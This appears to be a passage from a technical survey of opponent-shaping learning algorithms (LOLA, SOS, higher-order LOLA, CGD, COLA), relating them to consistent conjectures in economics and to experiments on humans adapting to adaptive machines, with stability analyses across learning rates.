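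In the master's thesis *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, which preceded the joint paper, Letcher (2018) traces the failure to two false assumptions that LOLA agents make about the opponent, that it is naive and that it reacts immediately. LookAhead agents assume only that the opponent is naive. At s = 1, a LookAhead rider predicts that the other will stay where it is. When both riders use LookAhead, this prediction is correct and both stay.

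The same holds in every game. The vector of the players' own gradients, ξ, is zero at a fixed point, so the LookAhead update (I − αH_o)ξ is zero too. The LOLA update then reduces to the shaping term, −αχ, which usually isn't zero and so pushes agents away from the fixed point.

Being pushed away from a fixed point can also benefit the agents. Letcher's thesis gives the example L¹ = xy − y and L² = −xy + x, which is the spiralling game with one extra term in each loss. Player 1 controls x and player 2 controls y, so neither controls the extra term in its own loss, and the extra terms don't affect naive learning or LookAhead. The only fixed point is the origin, where both losses are zero. With α = 0.1, LOLA agents settle near x = −0.08 and y = 0.12, where the losses are about −0.12 and −0.07. Both players do better there than at the origin, so a method that always returns them to the origin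 leaves them worse off than LOLA does.

### How SOS limits the shaping term

Dropping the shaping term altogether would leave LookAhead, whose agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. SOS keeps a fraction p of it. Write ξ₀ for the LookAhead update, (I − αH_o)ξ. The intermediate rule, which Letcher and colleagues call p-LOLA, is

ξₚ = ξ₀ − pαχ

The method is LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1. No constant p above zero solves the problem. In the tandem game with α = 0.1 and p = 1/2, the riders stop at s = 8/7, where each rider's loss is still about 0.16 higher than at s = 1.

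SOS therefore chooses p again at every step, using two constants a and b between 0 and 1:

1. Compute ξ, ξ₀ and χ at the current parameters.
2. Apply the alignment criterion. If the shaping part of the update, −αχ, has a non-negative inner product with ξ₀, set p₁ = 1. Otherwise set p₁ to a‖ξ₀‖² / ⟨αχ, ξ₀⟩, or to 1 if that is smaller.
3. Apply the size criterion. If ‖ξ‖, the length of ξ, is below b, set p₂ = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise set p₂ = 1.
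4. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and subtract αξₚ from the parameters.

The alignment criterion prevents the shaping term from cancelling the LookAhead update. The inner product of ξₚ and ξ₀ is at least (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖², so SOS can't stop where LookAhead would still move. For small α, LookAhead stops only where ξ = 0, so if SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game.

The size criterion makes SOS behave like LookAhead close to a fixed point. Because the criterion uses the square of ‖ξ‖, both ‖ξ‖² and its first derivative are zero at the fixed point, so the shaping term doesn't affect whether small displacements grow or shrink.

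The tandem game shows why SOS also needs the alignment criterion. With α = 0.1, LOLA's riders come to rest at s = 4/3, where ‖ξ‖ is about 0.94. This is well above b = 1/2, so the size criterion alone would allow full shaping and keep the riders there. But the shaping term exactly cancels ξ₀ at this point, so the alignment criterion, with a = 1/2, sets p to 1/2. The riders then move back towards s = 1 at half the speed of LookAhead. Once s is below about 1.18, the size criterion takes effect, and p shrinks from 0.08 at s = 1.1 to 0.0008 at s = 1.01. In the 300 runs by Letcher and colleagues, SOS always reached the stable fixed points, with an average loss of zero.

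Letcher and colleagues also tested the methods on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates samples and another tries to distinguish them from real data. The generator had to learn a distribution with many separate peaks. Under naive learning, it covered only some of the peaks at a time and jumped between them. Under LookAhead, it covered them all, but very slowly. LOLA and SOS both succeeded much sooner, but after 8,000 to 10,000 steps LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution, while SOS did not. This suggests that the instability isn't confined to toy games, though Letcher and colleagues report the drift without showing data and offer the two criteria only as a possible explanation.

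### What the theorems guarantee

Letcher and colleagues prove two main results about SOS. Both hold for any number of players and any a and b between 0 and 1, provided the losses are three times continuously differentiable and α is small enough.

- **Local convergence.** If H, the matrix of derivatives of ξ, is invertible at a stable fixed point, SOS converges to that point from every starting point close enough to it.
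- **Avoidance of strict saddles.** A strict saddle is a fixed point at which H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, such as the origin in the shared-loss game L¹ = L² = xy. Around each strict saddle there is a region in which SOS converges to the saddle from a set of starting points of measure zero. Agents that start at random in that region therefore almost surely don't end up at the saddle.

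LookAhead has both properties too, and SOS inherits them because the two rules agree to first order near a fixed point. The main work is to show that LookAhead converges. Displace the players from a stable fixed point by a small vector u. One step changes u to roughly u − αGu, where

G = (I − αH_o)H

If every eigenvalue of G has a positive real part and α is small, repeated steps shrink u to zero. Naive learning uses H instead of G, and the eigenvalues of H can have zero real part. In the spiralling game they are i and −i. LookAhead changes them to α + i and α − i, which turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

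The general proof follows the same idea. In directions where uᵀHu is positive, H already pulls the players back, and a small correction can't reverse that. In directions where uᵀHu = 0, Hu is at right angles to u, so naive learning has no inward pull. LookAhead's correction includes the term −αH², which adds α‖Hu‖² to uᵀGu, and this is positive because H is invertible. The rest of the correction comes from the diagonal blocks of H, and Letcher and colleagues use a change of coordinates to remove its influence. They then show that a single range of α works for all directions.

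The local convergence theorem requires H to be invertible, so it doesn't cover the tandem game, which motivated SOS. In that game H has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the line x + y = 1, in which nothing pulls the riders back to any particular point. A direct calculation shows that, at least for α = 0.1 and a = b = 1/2, SOS still brings s to 1 from any starting point. The difference d doesn't change, so it determines where on the line the riders stop.

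### What the theorems leave open

Local convergence results don't cover agents that start far from a stable fixed point. According to *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020), no reasonable method can offer a general guarantee of convergence for these agents. A method is reasonable in this sense if it stops only where ξ = 0 and almost surely avoids strict maxima, which are fixed points from which every player can lower its loss by moving its own parameters in any direction.

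Letcher constructs a two-player game whose only fixed point is a strict maximum, although both losses grow without limit as the parameters move far away. This couldn't happen with a single loss, because a loss that grows in every direction must have a minimum. A reasonable method cannot converge in this game, so it must either keep moving within a bounded region or drive both players to infinite losses.

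Adding a good fixed point doesn't restore the guarantee, since its basin of attraction can be arbitrarily small. Letcher also proves that SOS, LOLA and LookAhead almost surely fail to converge, for small enough α, in the zero-sum game

L¹ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −L²

Their parameters stay bounded but never settle. Whether large games of practical interest produce such cycles is an open question.

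The theorems also don't quantify "sufficiently small". The proof establishes that a suitable range of α exists but not how wide it is, and Letcher's thesis could only estimate the width numerically on random matrices.

The theorems also do not ensure that agents reach a good equilibrium. In another game from the thesis, L¹ = 2x² + 3xy and L² = 2y² + 3xy, the origin is a stable fixed point with an invertible H. SOS agents that start near the origin will converge to it, where both losses are zero. If they moved together to (t, −t), both losses would be −t², which falls without limit as t grows.

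When a game has several stable fixed points, the local guarantee applies equally to good and bad ones. Letcher built a game with two, where each player's loss is about −3.86 at one and 0.09 at the other. In 300 runs from random starting points near the origin, LOLA agents always reached the better one, while naive learners reached it 49 per cent of the time. This favours keeping as much of the shaping term as possible, though the evidence is experimental. Letcher and colleagues similarly set b to only 0.1 for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so that shaping would stay strong for longer and help the agents avoid poor fixed points. The convergence theorem holds for every b, but the choice of b may affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

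### Is SOS only a patch?

Willi and colleagues object that SOS makes "ad-hoc corrections" to LOLA without fixing its inconsistent assumptions. An SOS agent still predicts that its opponent will take a naive step, even when the opponent also uses SOS. The fraction p limits how far the agent acts on that prediction, but it doesn't depend on whether the prediction was accurate. In his thesis, Letcher considered a rule that would account for accuracy by comparing the opponent's predicted and actual steps, but he set it aside as too ad hoc.

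SOS is also hard to justify as the choice of a self-interested agent. Both criteria combine the gradients of all players, so an agent may have to reduce its shaping even when doing so raises its own loss. In the tandem game with the settings above, an SOS rider facing a naive rider stops pushing as s approaches 1 and gives up the unlimited gains that a LOLA rider would make. Lee and colleagues also point out that SOS needs at least as much information about the opponent as LOLA does.

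The case for SOS is that it removes the extra loss in the tandem game, while in the iterated prisoner's dilemma its agents learn almost the same policies as LOLA agents, mostly tit-for-tat. The objection about false beliefs is sound, but correcting those beliefs would not be enough to fix the failure in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues themselves prove that agents can move away from the game's stable fixed points even when their updates are consistent with each other.

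## What if each agent assumes that the other is learning-aware too?

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive learning step. Letcher's thesis named this error as one cause of their losses in the tandem game. Each agent could instead predict a LOLA step, but then neither would be using LOLA itself, so both predictions would be wrong again.

In this section, agents minimise losses, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they maximise payoffs, and in the economic examples, where firms maximise profits. As before, α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate.

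### Higher-order LOLA

Foerster and colleagues had already tested a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. A LOLA step contains second derivatives of the losses, so differentiating through it produces third derivatives, which are usually too noisy to estimate from sampled play. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where exact derivatives are available, two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each per round. When a second-order agent faced a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, even though its assumption about the opponent was correct. Foerster and colleagues took this as early evidence against an arms race of ever higher orders. They tried only one step size and did not report what happens when two second-order agents meet.

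Willi and colleagues define the whole sequence, which they call higher-order LOLA, or HOLA. Let h₁ⁿ and h₂ⁿ be the steps that players 1 and 2 take at order n. Order 0 is naive learning. Each further order comes from the one before:

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂[L²(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)]

Order 1 is exact LOLA. The loss in the first bracket depends on θ₁ directly and through h₂ⁿ, which is a function of both players' parameters, and the gradient includes both dependencies. An agent of order n correctly models an opponent of order n − 1 but not one of its own order. If the steps approach a limit as n grows, the difference between consecutive orders vanishes, and so does this error. Willi and colleagues call this limit infinite-order LOLA.

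They also define the property that the limit should have. Two update functions f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for all values of θ₁ and θ₂,

f₁ = −α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]

f₂ = −α∇₂[L²(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)]

Each agent's step is then the LOLA-style response to the step the other agent actually takes. Because the gradient passes through f₂, agent 1 must correctly predict both the step its opponent takes at the current parameters and how that step would change with θ₁.

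If the limit exists, it is consistent provided that the derivatives of each player's step with respect to the other player's parameters also converge. Let Ψ be the operation that puts a pair of update functions into the right-hand sides of these equations. Applying Ψ once raises the order of LOLA by one, so hⁿ⁺¹ = Ψ(hⁿ). If hⁿ approaches some h and the derivatives converge too, then both sides approach the same limit and h = Ψ(h), which is the definition of consistency. The condition on the derivatives is needed because Ψ uses them, and functions can converge while their slopes do not. For example, sin(nx)/n shrinks to zero as n grows, but its slope at x = 0 is always 1.

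### The orders in the tandem game

Recall that the tandem game has losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, and let s = x + y. Both riders take the same step at every order, and it has the form

hⁿ = (uₙ − 1)s + cₙ

The number uₙ is the share of an extra push that survives the opponent's reaction. If rider 1 raises x by one unit, an opponent of order n answers by taking a step that is lower by 1 − uₙ. Putting this form into the recursion gives

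uₙ₊₁ = 1 − 2αuₙ²

cₙ₊₁ = 2α(1 − uₙcₙ)

with u₀ = 1 − 2α and c₀ = 2α. The table shows where two riders of the same order come to rest when α = 0.1.

| Order | Resting value of x + y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (exact LOLA) | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 1.17 | 0.20 |

(The average loss of 4/9 in the previous section is for Taylor LOLA, which does slightly worse here than exact LOLA.) The values swing back and forth because the reaction each rider expects from its opponent does too. A first-order rider expects its naive opponent to take back 20 per cent of any extra push, so it pushes hard. A second-order rider expects only 13 per cent from a LOLA opponent and pushes less, and a third-order rider expects 15 per cent. The swings shrink quickly, and the values converge.

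At α = 1 it does not. There uₙ equals −1 at every order, so each rider expects the opponent to retreat by two units for every unit it pushes. Willi and colleagues prove that the step is

hⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s)

From s = 0, a naive rider raises its force by 2, a LOLA rider by 6, a second-order rider by 14 and a third-order rider by 30. The penalty (x + y)² gets steeper as the expected total grows, so a rider gains more from forcing its opponent to retreat when it expects that opponent to push harder. Each order therefore pushes roughly twice as hard as the one before, and reasoning further ahead takes the riders further from agreement.

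### Competitive Gradient Descent

A formula for infinite-order LOLA would avoid the recursion altogether. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, appeared to have found one. Their method, CGD, starts from a different view of ordinary gradient descent. With a single loss L, the step −α∇L is the Δ that minimises

(∇L)ᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖²/(2α)

The first term is a linear model of the loss, and the second is a penalty for moving far from the point where the model is accurate. With two players, linear models contain no interaction between the players' steps, and minimising them gives naive learning. CGD therefore adds a term for the interaction. Player 1 chooses its step Δ₁ to minimise

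(∇₁L¹)ᵀΔ₁ + Δ₁ᵀ(∇₁₂L¹)Δ₂ + (∇₂L¹)ᵀΔ₂ + ‖Δ₁‖²/(2α)

and player 2 does the same with its own loss. For almost every α, this small game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and CGD uses it as the players' joint step:

Δ = −α(I + αH_o)⁻¹ξ

As before, ξ stacks the players' own gradients, and H_o describes how each player's parameters affect the other player's gradient. Schäfer and Anandkumar leave out the second derivatives with respect to each player's own parameters, partly because, if these are large, the resulting equations can describe the players' worst choices instead of their best.

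CGD works well in the competitive games it was designed for. In the spiralling game, a naive step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², while a CGD step divides it by the same factor. Schäfer and Anandkumar also prove that CGD converges locally in zero-sum games under conditions on the curvature of the losses.

The link with LOLA comes from expanding the inverse matrix as a series, which is possible when α is small enough:

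(I + αH_o)⁻¹ = I − αH_o + (αH_o)² − …

Keeping only the term I gives naive learning, the best step if the opponent stands still. Adding −αH_o makes each player respond to an opponent who assumes that the player stands still, and each further term adds another level of reasoning about what the other player thinks. Schäfer and Anandkumar stated that the two-term version is the same as LOLA and that longer sums give higher-order LOLA. CGD would then be infinite-order LOLA in closed form.

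Willi and colleagues prove that this is wrong. The two-term version is −α(I − αH_o)ξ, which is the LookAhead update. They show by induction that the longer sums are higher-order LookAhead, in which each agent predicts a more sophisticated opponent but still treats the predicted step as fixed. CGD therefore contains no shaping at any order. In a Nash equilibrium of the small game above, player 1 takes Δ₂ as given, so the term (∇₂L¹)ᵀΔ₂ has no effect on its choice. A LOLA agent treats Δ₂ as dependent on θ₁, and differentiating the same term through Δ₂ produces the shaping term.

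The error is understandable because Schäfer and Anandkumar list the update rules side by side for zero-sum games. In those games the anticipation and shaping terms are equal, so LookAhead is the same as the original LOLA rule, which left out the anticipation term. The two rules differ only in other games.

Willi and colleagues use the tandem game as their counterexample. CGD changes each rider's force by

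f = −2α(s − 1)/(1 + 2α)

which is zero at s = 1. Take α = 0.1 and suppose the riders are there. According to CGD's own formula, if rider 1 pushed one unit harder, rider 2's next step would be lower by about 0.17. Putting that reaction into the consistency equation gives a forward push of about 0.033 for rider 1, whereas CGD gives zero. In general, the two sides of the equation differ by

4α²(s + 2α)/(1 + 2α)²

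which is zero only when s = −2α. If CGD's partial sums were the orders of HOLA, then CGD would be their limit and would satisfy the consistency equations everywhere. It does not, so they are not.

CGD players predict each other's steps correctly, at least within the local model, but each ignores how the other's step would change if its own parameters were different. This omission helps in the tandem game, where CGD riders settle at s = 1 and avoid the extra loss. It hurts CGD agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where they learn to defect.

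### Learning consistent updates

Without a formula, one could compute higher and higher orders of LOLA until they stop changing. This fails when the orders diverge, and it requires a lot of computation even when they converge, because order n generally needs derivatives of order n + 1. Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), instead searches directly for functions that satisfy the consistency equations.

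COLA uses two neural networks, f₁ and f₂. Each takes both players' parameters as input and outputs a step for one player. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a region of parameters. For games with polynomial losses, such as the tandem game, Willi and colleagues let each parameter range from −1 to 1. For games where the parameters are log-odds, they used −7 to 7, which covers probabilities from about 0.001 to 0.999.
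2. Draw random pairs (θ₁, θ₂) from this region and compute the step that each network proposes.
3. Measure how far the steps are from satisfying the consistency equations. For player 1 the mismatch is ‖f₁ + α∇₁[L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]‖, and for player 2 it is the corresponding expression. The consistency loss is the sum of the two, averaged over the sampled pairs.
4. Adjust the weights of both networks to lower the consistency loss, and repeat from step 2 until it stops falling.
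5. Stop training the networks and use them to train the players. At each learning step, add f₁ to θ₁ and f₂ to θ₂.

COLA needs only first and second derivatives. It uses first derivatives of the losses and of the networks to compute the mismatch, then differentiates once more to adjust the weights. HOLA needs higher derivatives with each order because each order contains the full formula for the order below it, whereas COLA uses a network in place of that formula.

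COLA's networks must learn the right step across a whole region, even though the players will visit only a small part of it, because the consistency equations contain the slope of the opponent's update function. That slope depends on the function's values at neighbouring points. This is easy with one parameter per player. In the tandem game at α = 1, COLA reduced the squared mismatch to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA.

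The iterated prisoner's dilemma, with five parameters per player, was much harder. At α = 1, COLA's consistency loss was about 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but not close to zero. At α = 0.03, COLA's loss was 0.16 and ordinary LOLA's was only 0.002, so LOLA was more consistent at that rate, even though COLA was designed to correct LOLA's inconsistency. This is because the naive and LOLA steps hardly differ when α is small, so LOLA's false assumption introduces little error, whereas the approximation error of COLA's network remains. COLA's results in this game are therefore for approximately consistent agents. Willi and colleagues leave finding more consistent solutions in this game to future work.

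COLA also requires a lot of agreement between the agents. Training uses both players' losses and produces both update functions together. Agent 1's prediction is correct only if agent 2 uses the f₂ from the same training run, or a very similar one.

### Several solutions, and none that keeps the riders in place

Agreement would be less of a problem if the consistency equations had only one solution. Willi and colleagues prove that they can have more than one, even among linear functions. In the tandem game, a consistent step of the form (u − 1)s + c must satisfy

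2αu² + u = 1

This is the earlier recursion for uₙ with the same value on both sides. It has two solutions for every positive α. At α = 0.1 they are u ≈ 0.854 and u ≈ −5.85. With the first solution, each step brings the riders closer to a resting point. With the second, each step carries them past the resting point and leaves them almost thirteen times as far away on the other side, so they never settle unless they start exactly at the resting point.

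Both solutions are consistent, but if each rider adopted a different one, each would mispredict the other. It therefore isn't enough for an agent to know that its opponent is consistent too. In practice COLA seems to avoid this problem. Willi and colleagues trained it five times each in the tandem game and in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In each game, the learned updates from different runs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In the tandem game at α = 0.1, they also agreed closely with sixth-order LOLA. HOLA approaches the first solution at this learning rate, the one whose steps shrink to zero as α does, which suggests that COLA had found that solution too.

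Under this solution, the riders rest at

s = 1/u

To see why, suppose both riders are at rest and rider 1 considers pushing harder by a small δ. The linear part of its loss would fall by 2δ. It expects a share u of the push to survive rider 2's reaction, so it expects the squared part to rise by 2suδ. These changes cancel when su = 1. Dividing 2αu² + u = 1 by u² and substituting s = 1/u gives s² − s = 2α. The average loss is s² − s, so it is exactly 2α. At α = 0.1, s is about 1.17 and the average loss is 0.20.

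Consistent riders therefore lose less than half as much as Taylor LOLA riders and about half as much as exact LOLA riders, but they still do worse than naive riders. Correcting the false beliefs removes only part of the damage, so inconsistency was not the whole cause of LOLA's arrogance. Willi and colleagues show more generally that no linear consistent solution of the tandem game preserves more than one of the game's stable fixed points, which fill the line x + y = 1. At α = 1, there is a consistent solution that preserves none of them.

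The remaining loss comes from incentives, so more accurate predictions cannot remove it. Each rider correctly expects the other to take back 15 per cent of an extra push, so both still push harder than naive riders do.

Consistency can also preserve the benefits of shaping. In Letcher's game with losses L¹ = xy − y and L² = −xy + x, both LOLA agents gain by leaving the only fixed point. Solving the consistency equations at α = 0.1 gives linear updates, and the players rest near x = −0.09 and y = 0.11. Their losses are about −0.12 and −0.08, almost the same as with LOLA.

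### Consistent conjectures in economics

Economists faced a similar problem long before LOLA. In 1924, Arthur Bowley described firms that choose their output based on a conjecture about how their rivals will react, an idea now known as conjectural variations. But almost any outcome can be an equilibrium given suitable conjectures. Bresnahan (1981), in *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures*, proposed narrowing the possibilities by requiring that the reaction a firm expects match its rival's most profitable reaction.

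Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, works out a simple case. Two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of A − B(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are their outputs and A and B are positive constants. Let λ be the change in its rival's output that a firm expects for each extra unit of its own. The firm's most profitable output then changes by

−1/(2 + λ)

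for each unit that the rival adds. If both firms expect no reaction (λ = 0), the true reaction is −1/2. If they expect −1/2, it is −2/3, and if they expect −2/3, it is −3/4. The sequence approaches −1, the only consistent conjecture.

This is the same kind of regress as in higher-order LOLA, and it leaves the players even worse off. If a firm expects its rival to cut output by one unit for every unit the firm adds, it believes that expanding won't lower the price, so it wants to expand as long as the price is above zero. Both firms reason this way, and together they produce so much that the price and their profits fall to zero. Firms that expect no reaction produce a third less and make a profit.

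Holt tested the prediction on 24 students at the University of Minnesota, who played in pairs for money and had a full table of payoffs in front of them. A pair would produce 12 units in total if it colluded perfectly, 16 at the Nash equilibrium, and 24 with consistent conjectures. In the final periods the mean and median totals were between 14 and 16, and no pair produced more than 21, so the students did not behave as though they held consistent conjectures.

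The theory also had trouble with uniqueness. Bresnahan later generalised his definition, and *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies the generalised version. Existence is also hard to guarantee. Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, note that positive results generally depend on specific settings, and Willi and colleagues leave open whether the COLA equations have a solution in every game. Dixon and Somma (2003) find that a population of firms with limited rationality can evolve towards consistent conjectures, which is an argument for consistency that doesn't require firms to reason their way to it.

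In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) analyse two-player games with quadratic costs. Each player conjectures that the other's action is a linear function of its own, plus a constant. In equilibrium, each action is best given the player's conjecture, and each conjecture matches the opponent's actual policy. Calderone and colleagues turn these conditions into a pair of matrix equations and study what happens when each player repeatedly revises its conjecture to match the opponent's best response. When each action is a single number, this process has two fixed points, usually one stable and one unstable. At α = 0.1, the recursion for u in the tandem game has the same pattern, approaching 0.854 and moving away from −5.85.

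Conjectural variations concern the opponent's complete response, while COLA concerns a single learning step, whose size α limits how far the opponent reacts. The tandem game shows how the two are related. As α grows, the first solution for u falls towards zero, so each rider expects the other to cancel almost all of any extra push, and the resting point 1/u grows without bound. With complete responses, the only candidate for a consistent conjecture is −1, as in Holt's market. Pushing then seems to carry no penalty, so each rider wants to push without limit and no equilibrium exists.

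### People and adaptive machines

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested several of these ideas on people. Each participant used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed the participant's cost, which also depended on the hidden action of a machine with its own cost. Both costs were quadratic, and the players' interests were neither identical nor directly opposed. Each of the three experiments had a different group of 20 people.

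In the first, the machine was a naive learner that followed the gradient of its own cost. When it didn't adapt or adapted very slowly, play was close to the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted quickly, play moved to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here the human, chooses the action that is best for it given how the other player will respond. The people came to benefit from the machine's predictable reactions, as a LOLA agent benefits from those of a naive opponent, even though they saw only the bar.

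In the second experiment, the machine's action was a linear function of the human's, plus a constant. After each pair of trials, in which only the constant differed, the machine estimated how the human's action depended on its own, and then switched to the policy that was best given this conjecture. The human adapted in turn. Over repeated rounds, the policies shifted from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The change was statistically significant in the policies, though not in the actions. The machine's estimates did not differ significantly from the predicted human policies, so they were about as accurate as the theory required. As with the tandem riders, this accuracy gave the machine no advantage, and the shift favoured the human at the machine's expense.

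In the third experiment, the machine varied the slope of its policy between trials, measured which slope gave it the lower cost once the person had adapted, and moved the slope in that direction. This steered people's actions to the machine's optimum and raised their costs, although they were still responding well to the costs they saw. The machine succeeded without a model of the person's cost function because it measured how its policy changed the outcome after the person had adapted, which the second machine's procedure never did.

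A person could in principle recognise the steering and choose a policy to counter it, and the machine could then reason one level higher. Chasnov and colleagues point out that this leads to an infinite regress. They did not observe one, and suggest that limits on what people and machines can compute may explain why. The participants also had little chance to start one, since they couldn't see the machine's actions and were told only to keep the bar short.

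## How does the learning rate decide whether learning converges?

The calculations so far mostly used a single number, α, wherever a learning rate appeared. It stands for three quantities that can differ:

- η₁, the agent's own learning rate, sets how far the agent moves at each step.
- β, the look-ahead rate, is the learning rate that the agent assumes its opponent uses.
- η₂, the opponent's real learning rate, sets how far the opponent moves.

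Willi and colleagues point out that the learning rate an agent assumes for its opponent may differ from the opponent's real rate, but they study only the case in which the two are equal. Letcher and colleagues also use a single rate, α, to keep the notation simple. When α rises, an agent takes longer steps and also expects longer steps from its opponent, so if learning breaks down at a high α, either change could be the cause.

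Agents minimise losses in the abstract games below. In the last three parts of the section, on populations and on Q-learning, they maximise payoffs.

### Which of the three rates matters?

The spiralling game, with losses L¹ = xy and L² = −xy, is simple enough to keep the rates apart. (Researchers usually call it the Hamiltonian game.) Suppose that player 1 uses LOLA and player 2 is a naive learner. Player 1 expects y to change by βx, so it follows the gradient y + 2βx, and one step of learning is

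x ← x − η₁(y + 2βx)

y ← y + η₂x

A standard stability calculation shows that the players reach the origin from every starting point exactly when

η₂/2 < β < 1/η₁ + η₂/4

If both real rates are 0.1, learning converges for any β between 0.05 and about 10. Player 1 can therefore overestimate its opponent's learning rate about a hundredfold, but cannot underestimate it by half or more. Its own rate η₁ affects only the upper limit. Above that limit, the term 2βx makes x overshoot zero and land farther from it than it started.

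A LookAhead player follows y + βx, which has only half the pull towards the origin, so learning converges only if β is greater than η₂. If the player's estimate is exactly right, with β equal to η₂, the players circle the origin forever. Convergence in this game therefore depends more on a strong enough pull than on an accurate forecast.

When both players use LOLA with the same η and β, each step multiplies their squared distance from the origin by

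(1 − 2ηβ)² + η²

At η = 0.9, this is below 1 for any β between about 0.31 and 0.80. So at this learning rate, two players converge with β = 0.5 but diverge with β = 0.9. At η = 1, no look-ahead rate makes them converge, because η² is already 1.

### Five rules with one shared rate

With every rate again equal to α, each rule in the table below moves the players from (x, y) to (Ax − By, Bx + Ay). The squares of the new coordinates sum to (A² + B²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by A² + B². The players converge if this factor is below 1.

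The last row needs the update that solves the consistency equations. Among linear functions, Willi and colleagues find exactly one solution:

f₁ = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²)

f₂ = −α(−x + 2αy)/(1 + 2α²)

| Rule | A | B | Factor | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | α | 1 + α² | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| LookAhead | 1 − α² | α | 1 − α² + α⁴ | 0.81 | 1 | 13 |
| LOLA | 1 − 2α² | α | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ | 0.50 | 2 | 53 |
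| CGD | 1/(1 + α²) | α/(1 + α²) | 1/(1 + α²) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Consistent update | 1/(1 + 2α²) | α/(1 + 2α²) | (1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)² | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Naive learners diverge at every learning rate α. LookAhead players converge when α is below 1, and LOLA players converge when α is below √3/2, or about 0.87. LOLA converges fastest at α ≈ 0.61, where each step cuts the squared distance by more than half. CGD and the consistent update converge at every α, and both converge faster as α grows.

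The consistent update is LOLA's step divided by 1 + 2α², and CGD's update is LookAhead's step divided by 1 + α², so the steps in each pair differ only in length. Starting from (1, 0) with α = 2, LOLA takes x to −7, while the consistent update takes it to 1/9. Dividing by 1 + 2α² keeps the step from overshooting as α grows, and in the limit the consistent update takes both players to the origin in one step.

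Willi and colleagues prove that, in this game, LOLA and SOS diverge from every starting point except the origin if α is greater than 1. They also prove that any linear solution of the consistency equations converges from every starting point at every positive α, and does so faster when α is larger.

SOS can also fail at rates slightly below 1, where its outcome depends on the starting point. In an example with α = 0.9, the constant b, which controls when SOS reduces shaping near a fixed point, is set to 1/2. More than 1/2 away from the origin, SOS applies the full shaping term and moves outwards as LOLA does. Within that distance, it reduces shaping enough to converge. This is consistent with the theorem of Letcher and colleagues, which guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points and for small α.

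The proposition covers only linear solutions in one zero-sum game with one parameter per player, whereas opponent shaping is motivated by games in which interests partly coincide. It doesn't rule out nonlinear consistent updates that behave differently, and it doesn't cover the neural networks that COLA trains to approximate a solution. It also doesn't show that tolerating a high α requires consistent shaping, since CGD tolerates a high α without any shaping.

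### The same question in the tandem game

In the tandem game, the losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, and s = x + y is again the riders' total force. A step of Taylor LOLA multiplies the distance between s and its resting point by

1 − 4α + 16α²

This is below 1 only if α is below 1/4. At α = 1/4 there is no resting point, and s rises by 1/2 at every step. Naive riders and LookAhead riders converge up to α = 1/2, so in this game the shaping term halves the range of learning rates at which learning converges. In the spiralling game, naive learners never converge and shaping helps.

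Exact LOLA avoids divergence at some higher learning rates, but this does little to help the riders. At α = 0.45, riders using exact LOLA converge to s = 91, where their average loss is 8,190, while naive riders converge to s = 1, where their average loss is zero.

At each step, CGD multiplies the distance from s = 1 by (1 − 2α)/(1 + 2α), whose size is below 1 for every learning rate α, so it always converges. Consistency alone doesn't determine whether the riders converge, because the tandem game has two linear consistent updates. At α = 1, one takes the riders to its resting point, s = 2, in a single step. The other triples their distance from its resting point at every step, so they diverge. The proposition about the spiralling game therefore doesn't hold for all linear solutions in the tandem game. In the experiments of Willi and colleagues at α = 1, COLA and CGD converged, while LOLA,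 SOS and eighth-order LOLA diverged. COLA had evidently learned the convergent solution, whose resting point is worse for both riders than CGD's.

### Where higher orders stop helping

The learning rate α also determines whether reasoning further ahead helps. As the order of higher-order LOLA (HOLA) rises, its updates become more consistent if α is small enough, but less consistent if α is above some threshold.

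For the simplest games, the recursion gives the threshold exactly. In the spiralling game, going up two orders multiplies the remaining error by −2α², so the steps converge when α is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Willi and colleagues also use the Balduzzi game, with losses

L¹ = x²/2 + 10xy

L² = y²/2 − 10xy

Here each player affects the other's gradient ten times as strongly, and the threshold is ten times lower, about 0.071. In the tandem game the threshold is 3/8, and at α = 1/2 the orders alternate forever between two different updates.

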